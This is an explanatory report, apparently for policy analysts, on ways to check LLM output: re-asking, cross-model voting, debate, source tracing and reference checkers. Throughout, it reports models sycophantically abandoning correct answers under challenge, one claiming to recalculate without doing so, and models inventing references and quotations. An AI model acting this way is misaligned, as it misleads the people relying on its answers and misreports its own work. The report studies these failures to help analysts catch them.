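| Llama 4 Scout | 12 of 127 | 6 of 73 | 18 of 127 | 14 of 73 |

Even for Gemini 3 Pro, the steadiest model, confirming an answer after being asked "Are you sure?" was only weak evidence that the answer was right. Before the challenge, 84.5% of its answers were right. Of the answers it confirmed, 87% were right, assuming it repeated its original answer whenever it stayed wrong. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two small models abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers when challenged but corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones.

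Newer models vary just as much. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and compared each reply to a challenge with a reply in the same chat without the challenge. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones, because a challenge usually led it to recalculate. It showed its working in 15% of replies without a challenge and in 70% to 91% of replies under four of the six polite challenges. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with working ended on the correct side.

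Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones, usually without showing any calculation. In one case, it had worked through 54 rounds correctly, but when the user disagreed, it said it was recalculating, showed no work and gave a wrong value.

A model may check its own claim better if the claim is presented as someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct an error in their own output but correct the same error when it comes from someone else. The rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5% on average and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

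Asking the model again takes seconds. It is most useful during drafting, when the analyst asks for a calculation to be redone in a new chat and doesn't hint at the expected result. This can catch errors in arithmetic or reasoning. But a model that can't search can't check whether an article exists, however many times the analyst asks.

### Asking other models

Shared errors make agreement between models weaker evidence that an answer is right. They also change how likely the majority is to be right when the models disagree. Suppose three models are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. In one case, their errors are independent. In the other, all three are wrong on the same 20% of questions, and each is independently right 87.5% of the time on the rest.

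| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| How often all three agree | 37% | 74% |
| Chance that a unanimous answer is right | 93% | 73% |
| Chance that a two-to-one majority is right | 70% | 87.5% |

When three models share errors, their unanimous answer is barely more reliable than a single model's. A split vote is a better sign than unanimity, because it rules out the questions that mislead all three. The analyst can't tell from the votes alone whether the models' errors are mostly shared or mostly independent, and needs their past answers to similar questions to judge.

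Advisers can disagree without anything having gone wrong. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers dissent in 61% of cases. A narrow vote should still lower confidence in the majority. If 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right in 94% of cases overall, but in only 85% of cases where the vote is 8 to 6.

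Comparing models works fairly well for finding nonexistent sources, because different models are unlikely to invent the same reference. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that when at least three models gave the same reference in response to the same prompt, it matched a real publication 95.6% of the time, compared with about one in six times when only one model gave it. Repeating the prompt with one model also helped. Over three runs, 88.9% of the references that appeared at least twice were real, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared once.

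There are exceptions, such as the nonexistent article on education governance that separate chats seem to have produced. The method also misses many real articles. Most pairs of models shared only 15% to 25% of their combined titles, so a real but little-known study may appear in just one list.

Asking each model separately is safer than pasting one model's objection into another's chat. A model that changes its answer after reading another's argument hasn't reached the same conclusion independently. In *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026), seven models answered multiple-choice questions and then read an argument for a wrong option. Each model abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of its right answers, with GPT-5.1 abandoning 23.4%.

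Asking two more models takes a few minutes and is best done early in the work, when a disagreement can show the analyst where to look. Comparing the answers can expose a wrong number or a bad inference if the models don't all make the same mistake.

### Hearing two sides argue

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, as part of a study of 507 people in five conditions. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

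Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). These percentages imply that 92 people were in this condition. In another condition, people questioned a single copy of Claude that argued for one of the two statements, which could be the true one or the false one. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance.

The gain is less impressive than it looks, because people in the debate condition started below the 50% they would have got by guessing and so had more room to improve. Their final accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about ten points, so it isn't clearly better than guessing. The nine-point difference between the two conditions' final scores could also be due to chance. Debate did seem to move people away from false beliefs, but many of them were still wrong afterwards.

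Weighting several people's votes by their confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the question after reading the debate did not improve accuracy. When a model replaced the human judge, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall could be due to chance.

Debate is best suited to catching bad inferences, because one side has a reason to attack them. It can miss a wrong number or a source that doesn't exist if both sides rely on it. A debate of this length requires reading up to 600 words about one question, so it makes sense for the one or two judgments that matter most, after the analyst has checked the facts.

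### Tracing a claim to its source

An analyst can ask the model for the exact passage behind each claim, then open the source and look for it. A quotation is easy to search for. This check would have exposed the false quotation in the Australian welfare review.

People can find the right passage and still miss an error. In the experiment on company emissions reports, online workers had the source table in front of them and caught most wrong digits, but they missed most figures that broke the rules for what to count. Tracing a figure to its source is therefore good at catching copying errors but much weaker when the number is copied correctly and measures something else. Analysts who know the subject might do better than these workers.

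A genuine quotation can also misrepresent its source, for example if the author states a view in one sentence and rejects it in the next. The analyst should read the surrounding paragraph and check how the source defines any number in the claim. This might take five minutes per claim, or 100 minutes for a briefing with twenty claims, so the analyst should start with those that could change the minister's decision.

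### Automated reference checkers

Software can do the simplest part of checking sources, which is confirming that each reference matches a real work. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that extracts each reference from a PDF and compares it with references it has already verified. If it finds no match, it searches the web and then scholarly sources such as Google Scholar. It marks a reference as fake if it can't find the work or if details such as the title or authors don't match.

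CiteTracer, described in *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026), works in a similar way but adds a third verdict for references it can't settle. These include references that call an author "Kate" in one place and "Katherine" in another, give page numbers that no database records, or cite non-academic sources such as blog posts. The third verdict is useful for policy briefings, which often cite documents that scholarly databases don't cover.

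Each team compared its own tool with others:

| Test | Checker | Faulty references caught | Real references wrongly marked as fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| References from real manuscripts (Shi and colleagues) | CiteAudit | 95% | 5% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 78% | 48% |
| | GPTZero | 72% | 47% |
| Real references and altered copies, in PDFs (Li and colleagues) | CiteTracer | 99.8% | 7% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 90% | 5% |
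| | Claude 4.7 Opus | 80% | 2% |
| | GPTZero | 67% | 37% |

Tests on artificially altered references can be too easy. In one such test, GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected none of 3,586 real references, but it rejected almost half of the real references taken from actual manuscripts. In a test on 957 references that conference organisers had rejected as fabricated, CiteTracer marked 97.1% as fake and the rest as unresolved. That set contained no good references, so it doesn't measure how often CiteTracer would raise a false alarm on real manuscripts.

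When few references are faulty, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. About 14% of the references in CiteAudit's test on real manuscripts were faulty. If only 50 in 10,000 were, CiteAudit would catch about 48 and wrongly flag more than 500 good ones. An editor would have to check every flagged reference by hand before accusing anyone. At the same rate, an analyst with twenty references would get about one false alarm, which takes a minute to resolve.

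Reference checks are quick and inexpensive. CiteAudit takes about 11 seconds to check ten references, and Russinovich and colleagues report that their own tool, RefChecker, costs about four cents per paper. According to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*, CiteAudit's web version is free for up to 500 references a day. The accuracy figures in that article are higher than those in the revised paper because they come from the first version of the study, which the revised paper has replaced. A reference check is best done right after drafting, before anyone spends time reading sources, and again if the references change.

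None of these tools checks whether a cited work supports the claim it is cited for. In the Australian review, a checker might have caught the wrong title on Terry Carney's article, but if the title had been right, it would have missed that the reference was misused.

### Confidence labels and longer explanations

A model's stated confidence can look more informative than it is. Saadat and Nemzer asked each model to rate its confidence in each answer from 1 to 100, then added that number to its score if the answer was right and subtracted it if the answer was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro had the best average, at 69.0. But it got 169 answers right and 31 wrong, so it would also have averaged 69.0 if it had given a confidence of 100 every time. The result therefore doesn't show that Gemini's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

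GPT-5.2 scored 42.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 39.4. They would have scored 33 and 31 if they had always claimed a confidence of 100, so their stated confidence was somewhat informative. These two models also abandoned correct answers most readily, so a model whose stated confidence is useful may still abandon a correct answer when challenged.

Labels may help more when they come from outside the model, as they seemed to in the follow-up trial with trained physicians. But that trial tested other models' ratings together with information about ChatGPT's general accuracy, so either could explain the gain.

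After people read a debate, their confidence can help indicate whether their judgments are right. Carro and colleagues found that debate readers were right in 61.3% of all their judgments, and in 74.0% of those they made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. But in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, where people used a single chatbot, their confidence was little guide to whether the chatbot was right. The tasks differed too much to show that debate explains the contrast.

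Longer explanations can help if they contain something the reader can check, such as a calculation or a quoted passage, but length alone is not a reason to trust them more. The summary of MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* notes that GPT-4 gave the consultants large amounts of data and analysis they hadn't asked for, which could overwhelm them.

Showing the working behind an answer can also make an error harder for a model to correct. Huang and Zhang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrong answers, some with a calculation that contained one mistake. Disputing an answer was 29 to 41 points less effective when it came with a calculation than when the wrong value appeared alone. An analyst may therefore get a better second look by leaving the first explanation out of the new chat.

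### One briefing taken through the checks

The ministry's ceasefire briefing cited a nonexistent article, gave a 30% base rate that mixed local truces with national agreements, and made a 35% forecast based on that rate. The table also includes a misdescribed source, an error the analyst may introduce while fixing the citation to the nonexistent article. The table's entries are based on both the test results and what each method examines.

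| Check | Nonexistent source | Misdescribed source | Wrong number | Bad inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model again | Only if it searches | Only if it reads the source | Mainly arithmetic slips | Sometimes |
| Other models | Often | Only if they read the source | If they don't share the error | If they don't share the error |
| Debate | Unreliable | Unreliable | If one side disputes it | Sometimes |
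| Tracing to the source | Yes | Usually, with careful reading | Copying errors, less often wrong definitions | Only if the source reveals it |
| Reference checker | Usually | No | No | No |

The analyst first runs a reference checker, which probably flags the article. The model then suggests a replacement, a real study with 30% in its main table, and the checker accepts it. The analyst opens the study and finds the number, but will miss the local truces without also reading what the table counts.

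Next, the analyst asks two other models for the base rate without mentioning 30%. If one gives 10%, the analyst has a reason to check the table again. If both have found the same study as the first model, all three give the same wrong figure. In a debate about the forecast, the side arguing that the ceasefire will hold might challenge the base rate, but only if it notices the problem.

If the analyst catches the error, the base rate falls to 10% and the forecast to 15%. If not, the briefing is just as wrong but more convincing, because its footnote now cites a real study that contains the number.

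Some errors could remain even if the analyst corrects the base rate. The five points added for recent shelling have no source to check, and the study's count of ceasefires may be wrong. The briefing may also omit something important, such as a guarantor's plan to withdraw. A debate might reveal the omission, but the other checks only test what the briefing includes.
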